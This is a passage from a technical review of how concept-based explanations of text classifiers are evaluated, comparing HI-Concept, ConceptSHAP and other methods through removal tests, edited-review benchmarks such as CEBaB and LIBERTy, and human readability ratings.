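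The T5 results are better evidence of failed training than of what causes the model's predictions, because removing concepts from an explanation that does not recover the predictions reveals little about the classifier. T5 can produce any of 32,128 tokens, so Zhao and colleagues kept the probabilities of the class names and combined the rest as "Other". The completeness-aware method then recovered none of T5's predictions on AG News, although guessing among the four categories would recover about a quarter. Presumably the rebuilt representation led to "Other" every time. PCA recovered 97.38% of the same predictions, so ten directions could hold the necessary information. On IMDB, the completeness-aware method had an average impact of 0.000 but an accuracy change of 20.21 points. This is possible only if the rebuilt probabilities were so nearly tied that a tiny shift reversed the answer.

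On the AG News articles, HI-Concept's concepts were also easier to name. One had keywords such as "football", "Yankees", "NFL" and "coach", while the keywords for a completeness-aware concept that seemed related to sport began with "one", "two", "gt" and "new". When BERT misclassified a world-news item about a basketball match as sport, the top HI-Concept concept highlighted "dream team", "game" and country names, while the top completeness-aware concept highlighted "as expected" and "on thursday". These are single examples, and they depend on the tracing method as well as on the concepts.

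### Do the added losses remove correlated features?

Zhao and colleagues tested the argument about correlation directly by adapting the artificial images of Yeh and colleagues, in which the first five shapes determine the labels. They made some irrelevant shapes more likely to appear with relevant ones. In the most correlated version, an irrelevant shape was present 75% of the time when its paired relevant shape was present and 25% of the time when it was absent.

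| Chance that a partner shape matches | Impact: completeness-aware method | Impact: HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correlation) | 0.070 | 0.102 |
| 65% | 0.038 | 0.084 |
| 75% | 0.069 | 0.123 |

HI-Concept's lead grew from 0.032 to 0.054, which Zhao and colleagues take as support for their argument. But HI-Concept already had a clear lead when the shapes were independent and there were no correlated features to avoid. Some of its advantage must therefore come from something else, most obviously its training for impact. Also, if the completeness-aware method were picking up more and more irrelevant shapes as correlation rose, the impact of its concepts should have fallen steadily, and it did not. Zhao and colleagues knew which shapes were relevant, so they could have counted how many each method found, but they report only a few example concepts.

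An ablation on BERT shows what each loss contributes. The dataset is IMDB in the caption but AG News in the text, and the full method's numbers match the AG News results exactly.

| Version of HI-Concept | Recovery accuracy | Impact | Change in accuracy on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.90% | 0.058 | 10.54 |
| Without causality loss | 99.92% | 0.029 | 2.95 |
| Without auto-encoding loss | 93.46% | 0.028 | 6.11 |
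| Without readability terms | 95.76% | 0.041 | 6.23 |
| Without prediction loss | 68.00% | 0.035 | 17.41 |

The causality loss doubled the impact with almost no loss of recovery accuracy. The auto-encoding loss raised recovery accuracy by more than six points, which fits the theorem of Kůr and colleagues that a small reconstruction error limits the error in the output. The version in the last row recovered only 68% of BERT's predictions but showed the largest change in accuracy on removal, so a high removal score can accompany a bad explanation.

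Zhao and colleagues also varied the layer, again with BERT on AG News. Impact was about 0.150 at layers 3, 6 and 9 but about 0.058 at layer 12, while recovery accuracy stayed close to 100% at all four layers. They attribute the difference to the use of a single summary vector at layer 12, since the earlier layers have a separate vector for each token and so allow finer changes. Concepts from the last layer were the most coherent and mostly matched one class each. Concepts from earlier layers mixed the classes, and one consisted mainly of adjectives such as "low", "big" and "closer". They recommend the last layer for debugging because its concepts are easier to read, though these concepts have the least impact by their measure.

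Of the runs with 3, 5, 10, 50 and 100 concepts, impact was highest with five, which is close to the number of news categories. Recovery was better with ten than with five, and the method failed to learn with 50 or 100. The main text's claim that more concepts lead to higher recovery accuracy can therefore be true only of the smaller numbers. The peak in impact near the number of classes raises an old worry that a set with one concept per class may do little more than restate the classifier's decision.

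Zhao and colleagues also asked four PhD students in AI-related fields to read 100 news articles with BERT's predictions, two students to an article, and choose up to three words that had most caused each prediction. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The chosen words had an average score of 0.83 under HI-Concept and 0.41 under the completeness-aware method. Zhao and colleagues call this an impact score, but they calculate it without removing anything, by multiplying the strength of the top three concepts in a text by each word's traced importance for them. The study therefore tests whether the highlighted words are ones people would expect, which may differ from the words BERT uses. They also give no average for the words nobody chose, so HI-Concept's scores may be higher for all words.

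*Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the study, adds a Llama model with seven billion parameters. AI Singapore reports that HI-Concept again improved on the other methods in both recovery and impact.

### Removal tests by other researchers

Le Bail and colleagues compared the same two methods on seven classifiers and four datasets, with 20 concepts each. They counted how often removing a concept flips the predicted label, so flips in opposite directions could not cancel. They also counted only texts in which the concept was active. Removing a concept from any other text has no effect, because scores below the threshold are already set to zero. Zhao and colleagues had used a threshold of 0.3 for the completeness-aware method but 0.1 for their own. The higher threshold sets concepts to zero in more texts, which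 would lower their average impact even if they had a large effect when active.

The gap remained on IMDB:

| Classifier | Recovery accuracy: completeness-aware method | Recovery accuracy: HI-Concept | Labels flipped: completeness-aware method | Labels flipped: HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.74% | 99.77% | 3.30% | 38.53% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 99.40% | 99.97% | 0.00% | 24.05% |
| Pythia-410M | 99.48% | 99.94% | 0.00% | 39.14% |
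| Pythia-1B | 99.75% | 99.90% | 0.21% | 25.45% |
| GPT-J | 99.74% | 99.94% | 0.00% | 59.33% |
| Mistral-7B | 93.34% | 98.69% | 0.43% | 17.14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.52% | 99.58% | 1.16% | 0.48% |

For the first five classifiers, the two methods' recovery accuracies differ by at most 0.6 points, while their flip rates differ by 24 to 59 points. This is much stronger evidence than the original result for BERT, although each figure comes from a single training run. Llama is an exception because HI-Concept recovered nearly all of its predictions, but removing a concept almost never changed one.

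Le Bail and colleagues point out that HI-Concept's lead is to be expected, because its training includes a close proxy for the measure. They also tested how coherent the concepts were, by using a separate language model to embed the texts that activate each concept and measuring how similar the embeddings were. Averaged over the datasets, HI-Concept's concepts were less coherent than the completeness-aware ones for all seven classifiers.

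An image study found the same divergence among methods that do not train on the removal score. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) explained a classifier of eye diseases in retinal photographs. They ranked each method's concepts, then measured how much performance returned as they inserted the top concepts and how much was lost as they deleted them.

All four methods recovered at least 99% of the predictions and had the same insertion score, 0.980, but their deletion scores differed widely:

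| Method | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| ICE | 0.455 |
| CRAFT | 0.850 |
| FACE | 0.863 |
| LAD (their method) | 0.954 |

Explanations with similar recovery and insertion scores can have very different deletion scores. Language-anchored decomposition (LAD) starts from short descriptions, such as "pointy ears", that a language model proposes for each class. A second model scores how well each description fits each region of an image, and LAD learns the directions that best rebuild the classifier's representation from those scores. When Akash and colleagues replaced the fixed scores with learned ones on ordinary photographs, recovery accuracy stayed at 1.000, but the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507.

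FACE, which trains its concepts to reproduce the classifier's outputs, had the best deletion score on two collections of ordinary photographs, with 0.939 against LAD's 0.902 on one of them. A low deletion score can also result from a poor ranking, if the method deletes the most important concepts last. Even so, the scores show that concept sets with near-perfect recovery can have very different effects when removed.

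### What a small effect can mean

Removing a concept may have little effect because the classifier doesn't use it, as Zhao and colleagues suppose, or because other concepts in the set carry the same information, as with the duplicates discussed earlier. Redundancy is especially likely on IMDB, where 10 or 20 concepts describe a decision between two classes. In tests by Le Bail and colleagues, the average completeness-aware concept was active in 46% of the reviews BERT classified, about what one would expect if many of the concepts each represented one of the two classes.

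Removing related concepts together can expose redundancy. For a classifier of news articles, Le Bail and colleagues assigned each concept to the class in which it was most active, then removed a growing share of each class's concepts. With an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the first removals did less damage than with the other methods. Once all of a class's concepts were gone, the damage was about as great as with ClassifSAE, their own variant, which discourages concepts from being active in too many texts. The autoencoder's concepts mattered as a group, but they overlapped, so removing only some of them understated their importance.

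However, removing a whole set of concepts through the recovery network cannot show whether the original classifier used any of them. With every score at zero, the network receives the same input for every text and must give every text the same prediction, so accuracy will fall to the level of guessing either way.

### What a large effect can mean

A similar problem affects the removal of single concepts. Consider again the invented classifier that relies only on ratings such as "2 out of 10". Suppose its representation has two numbers, one for the rating and one for the review's tone, and its head uses only the rating. Half of the reviews are positive, and tone agrees with the rating in 97% of all reviews. The explanation has a single concept, which scores 1 for a favourable tone and 0 otherwise. The recovery network can learn to turn a favourable tone into a high rating, so the head reproduces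 97% of the classifier's decisions.

Setting the concept score to zero makes the recovery network classify every review as unfavourable, and recovery accuracy falls to 50%. By the definition of Zhao and colleagues, the concept therefore has a very large impact. Yet removing tone from the real representation while leaving the rating intact does not change the classifier's predictions at all. The large impact comes entirely from the recovery network, which had no other input.

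The auto-encoding loss offers some protection because it also requires the reconstruction to match the rest of the representation, which favors keeping rating and tone apart. But ten concepts cannot preserve everything in a vector with hundreds of numbers, so the recovery network still has to infer some features from others. HI-Concept's high scores show that its explanation depends on each of its concepts, which is useful, but they do not establish that the classifier depends on each of them.

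Its training schedule may add to the problem. In the second half of training, the recovery network is fixed while the concept vectors are adjusted to make the output change as much as possible on removal. This could favour vectors whose removal produces inputs to which the recovery network responds erratically. If two concepts are nearly always active together, setting only one to zero creates a combination that the recovery network has rarely received, even though each concept on its own is inactive in many texts. The network's output may then not resemble the representation of any real text.

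*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) avoids both difficulties, though it studies data other than text. It fills in concept values from matching examples instead of using zeros, and its measure of effect uses none of the quantities in the training objective. A similar measure for text classifiers would test HI-Concept more fairly, because the substituted values would come from real texts.

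### Removal from the real representation

The more direct test removes a concept from the representation the classifier computed. Yeh and colleagues used it in one of their 2019 definitions of completeness, and Tigges and colleagues used it to show that a language model relies on a sentiment direction. Garg and colleagues applied it to discovered concepts in four language models. For each text, they found the token that most influenced the prediction and the concept nearest to that token's vector. They then removed the component along this concept from the text's summary vector. For models without a summary marker, they used the average of the token vectors instead.

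The effects varied widely by model and method. On film reviews with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, removing the concepts found by the paper's own method reduced accuracy by 93%, while removing those found by simple clustering reduced it by 29%. With Llama, the reductions were 13% and 14%, and removing concepts found by sparse autoencoders had almost no effect. As a control, the researchers removed a concept that the method had assigned to other tokens. In eight of nine comparisons, this reduced accuracy less than removing the identified concept, so the effect depends on which direction is removed.

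The 93% drop left an accuracy of 5.9% on a task with two classes, where erasing the sentiment would have left about 50%. Nearly every answer was reversed, so inverting the answers would give 94% accuracy. The reversal probably happens because the test chooses a different concept for each review. A positive review loses a direction typical of positive reviews and ends up on the negative side, and the opposite happens to a negative review. The altered vectors still distinguish the two classes, but they lie where real vectors of the other class would be.

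Garg and colleagues also did not pass the altered vectors to the original classifier. They instead measured the accuracy of a separate small network, which they had trained to predict the true labels from unaltered summary vectors. Their results therefore show that the concepts lie along directions useful for the task, but not that the classifier's own head uses them.

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) measures how removing a concept affects the model's own output, but it uses concepts from a prepared list instead of discovered ones. The researchers asked Gemma-2 and Mistral models to classify news articles and legal documents and then explain their answers. For each concept in an explanation, they computed a direction by subtracting the average representation of texts without the concept from that of texts with it. They then subtracted increasing amounts of this direction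 from the model's representation at the last token and recorded the probability of the original answer. They counted the concept as important only if the trend in that probability was statistically reliable. They subtracted at most one full length of the direction, because stronger interventions can make a model collapse.

On legal documents, an average of only 53% of the concepts that the largest Gemma model cited for its correct answers passed this test, compared with 95% for Mistral. Bhan and colleagues had included only concepts that a linear classifier could detect in at least one layer, so a model may represent a concept, and even cite it as a reason, without depending on it. However, the 53% figure may understate how much the model uses these concepts, because the intervention changes only the last token's vector. The vectors of earlier tokens keep their information about the concept,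 and later layers can copy it back.

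## Comparing explanations with edited texts

Editing the text instead of the representation leaves the classifier unchanged. For example, someone rewrites a restaurant review to change only what it says about the service, then runs the classifier on both versions. The difference between the outputs is the effect of the edit, measured without a recovery network or an altered vector. Researchers can then test whether an explanation based only on the original review predicts that difference.

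### Measuring one change to one review

Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, call this quantity the individual causal concept effect. In theory, it compares the review a customer wrote with the one the same customer would have written about the same visit if one concept had been different. Nobody can observe that second review, so they use a version x′ that a person has edited. With f(x) as the classifier's list of class probabilities,

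effect = f(x′) − f(x).

One of their toy reviews reads "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." The edited version has a friendly waiter. Suppose a classifier assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for negative, neutral and positive to the original review, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to the edited one. The effect of changing the service from negative to positive is then the difference, (−0.1, −0.3, +0.4).

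The error of an explanation is the average distance between its predictions and these effects:

error = mean of dist(f(x′) − f(x), E(x, c → c′)),

where E(x, c → c′) is the effect that the explanation predicts for changing the concept from value c to value c′. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists. Cosine distance compares only their directions: it is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposed. The norm difference compares only their lengths. For the waiter example, three possible predictions have these errors:

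| Predicted effect | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, −0.1, +0.2) | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| (+0.1, +0.1, −0.2) | 0.75 | 1.96 | 0.26 |
| (−0.15, −0.35, +0.50) | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The first prediction has nearly the right direction but is only about half as large as the real effect. The second is the exact opposite of the first but has the same norm difference, so a good score on norm difference alone is little evidence that a prediction is accurate.

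Restaurants with good service often have good food too. If we just compared the classifier's average output for reviews that praise the service with its average output for reviews that criticise it, we would attribute some of the food's effect to the service.

### The CEBaB benchmark

CEBaB, short for Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark, began with 2,299 reviews from the booking website OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited these reviews to change the opinion of one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise), which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled each aspect in each text as positive, negative or unknown (no opinion expressed), and five gave the text an overall rating from one to five stars.

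For 99% of the edits, the majority label for the aspect matched the editor's goal. But in one pair, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" became "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!", and the majority rating rose from one star to five. The benchmark records this as a change in ambiance from negative to unknown, although the edit reversed the customer's opinion of the whole visit. Abraham and colleagues also had 176 cases in which the same review was edited twice with the same goal. In most of these cases, the majority ratings of the two edited versions differed by no more than one star.

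The pairs show how edits change a classifier's predictions, even before anyone tests an explanation. Changing a review's opinion of the food from negative to positive raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average and people's ratings by 1.84. The same change for service raised BERT's predictions by 1.42 stars but people's ratings by only 0.98, so BERT seems to give service more weight than readers do.

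Abraham and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older type of network) to predict a review's overall rating in two, three or five classes. They compared explanation methods with a simple baseline, which looks up another real review whose aspect labels match those of the edited text. For the lobster review with a friendly waiter, the match might be "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." The baseline's prediction is the classifier's output for the matched review minus its output for the original. If the classifier gave the pizza review probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, subtracting the original review's probabilities would give the last row of the table above.

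These are the errors for BERT with five classes:

| Method | What it does | Told the direction of the change? | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Subtracts two random outputs | No | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Look-up baseline | Finds a real review with the right labels | Yes | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Predicts the output from aspect labels by logistic regression | Yes | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
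| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for two groups of reviews | Yes | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | Removes an aspect from the representation by repeated projection | No | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | Trains a second model to lose an aspect | No | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Measures sensitivity along a concept vector | No | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP, adapted | Divides the prediction among aspects | No | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |

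The look-up baseline had or shared the lowest error in 19 of the 36 combinations of classifier, number of classes and distance, and S-Learner did in 13. Most of the baseline's success was in predicting the size of effects, where it was best or tied for best in 11 of 12 cases. On direction, it never did better than tie for first. Still, simply finding a similar review worked better overall than methods designed to explain classifiers, which is a poor result for those methods.

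### What the ConceptSHAP result measures

ConceptSHAP did not beat random predictions on direction in any setting. Its cosine distances were:

| Classifier | Two classes | Three classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| RoBERTa | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| GPT-2 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| LSTM | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

TCAV stayed between 0.99 and 1.02 throughout. ConceptSHAP did better on the size of effects, ranking third for all four five-class classifiers. On L2 distance, which combines size and direction, it was worse than random in 10 of 12 settings.

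Abraham and colleagues had to change the method considerably before they could test it. The original score describes a whole dataset rather than a single review, so they replaced the completeness of each subset of concepts with the class probabilities that a recovery network and the prediction head give for one review. The Shapley formula then gives each concept a list of contributions, one for each class.

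They also defined the concepts themselves instead of using ones the method discovered. As in TCAV, they built a vector for each aspect from reviews that express a view of it and reviews that do not. The vector for food therefore represents giving an opinion of the food, whether positive or negative, which makes it a poor starting point for predicting whether an edit will raise or lower a rating.

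The adapted method also received no information about the direction of the change. Its output is the same whether the editor makes an unmentioned aspect positive or negative, although these edits usually have opposite effects. The look-up baseline, S-Learner and CONEXP did receive the direction. But the missing information can't be the whole explanation, because INLP did not receive it either and had the lowest cosine distance for both BERT and RoBERTa with five classes. The original text often shows the direction. For example, a complaint about the service can only be removed or turned into praise.

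For BERT and RoBERTa, ConceptSHAP's cosine distance was above 1 in every setting, so its predictions tended to point the wrong way. Abraham and colleagues leave the reason open, but it may partly be a difference in sign. A Shapley value measures what a concept adds to the prediction. In a review that complains about a rude waiter, the service lowers the rating, but an edit that removes the complaint raises it. INLP subtracts the prediction with the concept from the prediction without it, which gives the correct sign for such an edit. Reversing the sign of every ConceptSHAP prediction would turn a cosine distance of d into 2 − d. BERT's distance for two classes would fall from 1.20 to 0.80, almost the same as INLP's 0.79. For five classes it would become 0.89, still much worse than INLP's 0.59, and the GPT-2 and LSTM results would hardly change.

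The four aspect vectors had a completeness score above 0.9 for every classifier, although they were trained only to detect whether a review expresses a view of each aspect. As with the film reviews, a flexible recovery network may be able to extract sentiment from almost any set of directions. The concepts were nearly complete and had obvious names, but they were not useful for predicting which way the classifier's output would move. The adaptation is responsible for some of that failure, but the completeness scores did not reveal it.

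CEBaB supplied the concepts, so these results do not show how well concepts discovered by Yeh and colleagues' method would do. The edited pairs could test those too. One would compute the concept scores of both versions of a review, rebuild both predictions from them, and compare the change in the rebuilt predictions with the change in the classifier's own predictions. For the invented classifier that relies only on typed ratings, an edit to the tone alone would expose the misleading concept. This test would need no labels for the discovered concepts and no change to the method.

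### Later methods on CEBaB

Unlike the methods in the original comparison, the explainer in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) learns from edited reviews. This explainer, a proxy model, starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to match the classifier's output on ordinary reviews. When a special token for, say, "service becomes positive" follows the review, the proxy learns to give the output that the classifier produces for the edited version. A second variant replaces the token with a change to the proxy's representation, where a block of 192 numbers is reserved for one aspect. It swaps that block for the same block from another review that has the desired value for the aspect.

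For the five-class BERT classifier, both variants had an L2 error of 0.45 and cosine errors of 0.35 and 0.36. The best earlier results were 0.74 for L2 error and 0.59 for cosine error. Adding the edited reviews to S-Learner's training data reduced its cosine error only from 0.63 to 0.60, so the extra data alone does not explain the improvement. When Wu and colleagues replaced the human edits with real reviews that matched on all the other aspects, the proxies' cosine errors rose to about 0.45.

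These results show that effects on CEBaB are fairly predictable. But a proxy model is another large network, trained on 19,684 pairs that include edits by the same crowd workers. It can predict that friendlier service will raise the rating without showing which part of the original classifier is responsible.

A language model can also write the edited review, which is then run through the classifier. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, compared this approach with several ways of looking up real reviews. One of these, causal matching, trains a network to place a review near edited versions with the desired change and far from versions with some other change. The errors below are averages over the three distances and five classifiers, two of them versions of Llama 2. In the last column, each prediction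 is an average over ten generated or retrieved texts.

| Method | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, shown none | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Causal matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Look-up baseline | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the desired value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated edits did best by a wide margin. Matching was up to 1,000 times faster, but the available reviews limit how well it can work. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the collection being searched, the error of causal matching fell from 0.52 to 0.09. Evidently the trained network could find a good match when there was one, which was seldom the case among the real reviews.

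They also propose order-faithfulness, a weaker requirement than predicting effects accurately. If an explanation ranks one change above another, the first must have the larger effect on the classifier. They prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactual texts always meet this requirement if those texts get, on average, the same predictions as true counterfactuals would. This result does not guarantee order-faithfulness when a language model makes the wrong edits. They also prove that a method using only observed data can fail the requirement, because a hidden common cause can reverse the order of two effects without changing the data.

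Both kinds of method also assume a complete list of the relevant concepts. Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, point out that if one is missing, the estimated effects of the others can include part of its influence. They hid one or two of CEBaB's four aspects from each explainer. Their own method fits a linear model to the classifier's output using the remaining aspects and some "pseudo-concepts". These are extra variables taken from the representation and made to be at right angles to the known aspects. With two aspects hidden, their method's L2 error for BERT was 1.02, compared with 1.29 for S-Learner and 1.01 for the proxy model.

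However, the pseudo-concepts probably do not remove the bias. In an ordinary least-squares fit, adding variables orthogonal to the existing ones leaves the existing coefficients unchanged. In Gao and Chen's version, both S-Learner and their method subtract the classifier's actual output for the original text from a fitted output for the edited text. A model that fits the original text more closely will therefore have a smaller error, even if its estimate of the concept's effect is no better.

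### Texts generated from a causal model

CEBaB's reviews are short, and its four aspects have a simple structure. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a benchmark with longer texts and concepts that influence one another. It covers three tasks: predicting from an interview whether a nurse will experience workplace violence, diagnosing a disease from a forum post, and rating a job applicant from a personal statement. The texts average between 311 and 351 words.

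For each task, Toker and colleagues wrote a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each concept from its causes and some random noise. In the job task, an applicant's education level is

E = 0.4 × (R + A + G) + noise, rounded and kept between 0 and 3,

where R, A and G are numerical codes for race, age group and gender. Take a Hispanic woman aged between 33 and 44, with R = 1, A = 1, G = 0 and noise of 0.35. The sum is 1.15, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Changing her gender code to 1 and keeping the noise fixed gives 1.55, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. The new education level then affects work experience, certificates and the other concepts that depend on it.

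GPT-4o writes one personal statement from the original concept values and another from the changed ones, using the same invented persona and outline and no sampling randomness. The reference effect is the difference in a classifier's output between the two texts. Changing one concept here also changes the concepts it affects, whereas an edit in CEBaB is meant to leave the other aspects alone.

The benchmark uses an error distance, which is the mean of CEBaB's three distances, and a numerical form of order-faithfulness. The second measure compares two possible changes to the same text. For each class, it calculates the difference between their real effects and the difference between their predicted effects. The score is the fraction of classes for which these two differences have the same sign. If the real differences are (−0.1, −0.2, +0.3) and the predicted ones are (−1, +2, −1), the signs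 agree for one class out of three. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter, so the measure also works for importance scores that are not probabilities. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

### Results on LIBERTy

Toker and colleagues explained five classifiers. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small Qwen 2.5 model on the generated texts, and used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without training. These are the averages for predictions about individual texts:

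| Family | Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated edits | Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrites the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | Look-up baseline | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | Similarity of concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on representations | General sentence model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching on representations | DeBERTa, not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
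| Matching on representations | DeBERTa, trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Concept erasure | LEACE (disease task, three classifiers) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method matches texts using a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same labels as the classifiers. One of the five classifiers is also a DeBERTa model trained on this task. For that classifier, the method had an error of 0.16 and an order-faithfulness of 0.88, compared with 0.48 and 0.70 for GPT-4o. Some of the method's lead therefore comes from the similarity between the matching model and the DeBERTa classifier, although it was also the best method for GPT-4o.

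Generated edits, the best approach on CEBaB, ordered effects no better than guessing. This does not contradict the proof by Gat and colleagues, because the generated texts evidently did not get the same predictions as the reference texts. The choice of prompt may have lowered the score slightly. In a trial on the job task, telling Gemini to take account of all the other concepts gave an order-faithfulness of 0.58, compared with 0.54 for the prompt that Toker and colleagues later used. That difference is too small to bring generated edits level with matching.

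The benchmark includes a version of ConceptSHAP, but only for ranking concepts by their overall importance to a classifier. As with CEBaB, the concepts came from the benchmark and their vectors from TCAV. Toker and colleagues applied it to the three classifiers they had trained. The following averages for order-faithfulness cover those same three classifiers:

| Method | Violence | Disease | Job applicants |
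|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP with TCAV vectors | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Generated edits | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Look-up baseline | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| DeBERTa matching, trained on the task | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

In total, ConceptSHAP put 88 of 210 pairs of concepts in the right order, fewer than the 105 expected from guessing. For the DeBERTa-based disease classifier, the three most influential symptoms were sensitivity to light, facial pain and dizziness, whereas ConceptSHAP's top three were dizziness, nasal congestion and weakness.

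This is a second poor result for importance scores computed on supplied concepts, but two problems make it harder to interpret. The reference ranking uses the average size of a concept's effect on the output, whereas ConceptSHAP is designed to measure a concept's contribution to accuracy, and the two can rank concepts differently, as they did for the film reviews. The concept vectors are also questionable for some tasks, because TCAV needs examples with and without the concept, and it is not obvious what an applicant "without" a gender would be. Toker and colleagues applied LEACE only to the disease task for this reason, since a symptom can be absent. The disease task is therefore the fairest one for ConceptSHAP, and its score there was the lowest of the three.

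### Whether generated texts are a fair reference

Toker and colleagues argue that their causal models do not have to match the real world, because an explanation of a classifier should be right about any text the classifier reads, including a synthetic one. The classifier's response to each pair of texts shows how it behaves, whether or not race and education are related in the way the equations assume.

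It is harder to tell what caused the response. Thirteen people checked samples of the texts and found that 94.2% of the intended concept values were stated or could be inferred, though only 84.7% in the job task. They rated the pairs 4.44 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written both texts in a parallel world. But the two texts in a pair can differ in ways that no equation requires. In a published example, GPT-4o rewrote a marketing applicant's statement to change her socioeconomic status from low to medium. It also added a mention of opportunities to lead teams. If a classifier scores the new version higher, the benchmark attributes the whole difference to socioeconomic status.

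Toker and colleagues think generated edits did well on CEBaB because people and language models both make the smallest edit needed. If so, CEBaB partly measures how well a method imitates human editors. That is plausible, but LIBERTy has its own bias. Its matching methods search texts that GPT-4o wrote from the same equations, so the retrieved texts already reflect how gender affects education in this artificial world. Gemini edits texts without that information. Its edits could be a good guide to what happens when only the gender in a statement changes and still score badly, because the reference text also has a different degree.

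CEBaB is therefore better suited to testing whether a classifier responds to a concept itself, and LIBERTy to testing how the classifier's output would change if the concept and its consequences changed together. The adapted ConceptSHAP performs poorly on both benchmarks, which makes the poor results more convincing.

### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

Researchers can also use LIBERTy to study the classifiers directly. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in all the class probabilities when a concept changes, then compare the total with the effect the equations give for that concept on the correct label.

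| Task and concept | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Effect in the equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence: race | 0.724 | 0.224 | 0.484 |
| Violence: gender | 0.594 | 0.227 | 1.271 |
| Violence: age | 0.300 | 0.226 | 1.154 |
| Violence: department | 1.203 | 0.227 | 1.232 |
| Job: race | 0.417 | 0.374 | 0.636 |
| Job: gender | 0.208 | 0.283 | 0.369 |
| Job: age | 0.355 | 0.397 | 0.913 |
| Job: education | 0.679 | 0.437 | 1.357 |

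Toker and colleagues conclude that the two models respond only weakly to demographic concepts, and suggest that training to reduce bias is the likely reason. The figures for gender and age fit this conclusion, but others do not. In the violence task, GPT-4o responded to race more strongly than any other classifier did, and more strongly than the equations warrant. Llama responded weakly to everything in that task, including the nurse's department. No comparison with the models before this training is available to test the suggested reason.

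In the job task, the low figures for gender and race may simply reflect GPT-4o's weak response to education. In the equations, gender and race affect an applicant's rating only through education, and GPT-4o's response to education was half the size of the effect in the equations. Its response to gender was 56% of the corresponding effect and its response to race 66%, roughly what one would expect from a model that gives too little weight to degrees. Even a classifier that ignored gender completely would show some sensitivity to it here, because changing the gender often changes the degree. Testing whether a model treats men and women differently would require changing the gender while keeping the education the same.

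## Whether readers can understand and use the concepts

To use an explanation, a reader has to name each concept from its examples and then use it to predict what the classifier will do with a new text. The tests with edited texts didn't measure whether readers can do this, because they only compared the explanation's numbers with the classifier's.

### Rating concepts by their examples

People usually judge a concept by looking at the words or snippets that activate it most. Yeh and colleagues ran such studies with images but not with film reviews. Li and colleagues ran them for 200 concepts from Pythia-70M, half of which were neurons (single coordinates of the representation) and half directions found by a sparse autoencoder.

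Three people rated the readability of every concept from 1 to 5, once for the input side and once for the output side. For the input side, they saw ten passages with the concept's activations marked, along with the 20 tokens that most affected those activations. For the output side, they saw the 20 tokens the model scored highest when the concept's direction replaced its representation. A shared topic, grammatical pattern or common word form counted as readable.

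The raters mostly agreed. Kendall's τ averaged 0.77 for the input side and 0.75 for the output side, where 1 means two people ranked everything in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

Li and colleagues then looked for an automatic substitute. The best one takes the tokens that activate a concept most, together with the context words that influence them, and averages the cosine similarity between their embeddings (the vectors that the model assigns to individual tokens):

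similarity(x_i, x_j) = e(x_i) · e(x_j) / (‖e(x_i)‖ ‖e(x_j)‖).

An older measure from topic modelling counts how often two words occur in the same text. It ranked a concept for compass directions 172nd out of 200, because a passage that mentions "north" often mentions no other direction. The cosine measure ranked the same concept first. In a third approach, GPT-4 describes a concept and then predicts its activations from the description. This approach cost about a dollar per concept, and its scores changed too much when Li and colleagues repeated the measurement.

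The cosine measure correlated with people's input ratings at τ = 0.56, and the GPT-4 score at τ = 0.54. Both correlations are well below the agreement between two people, so the cosine measure is better suited to sorting a large collection than to judging one concept. It also uses embeddings from Pythia, the model under study, so it could give a concept a high score because its words have similar embeddings, even if a person would find the concept puzzling.

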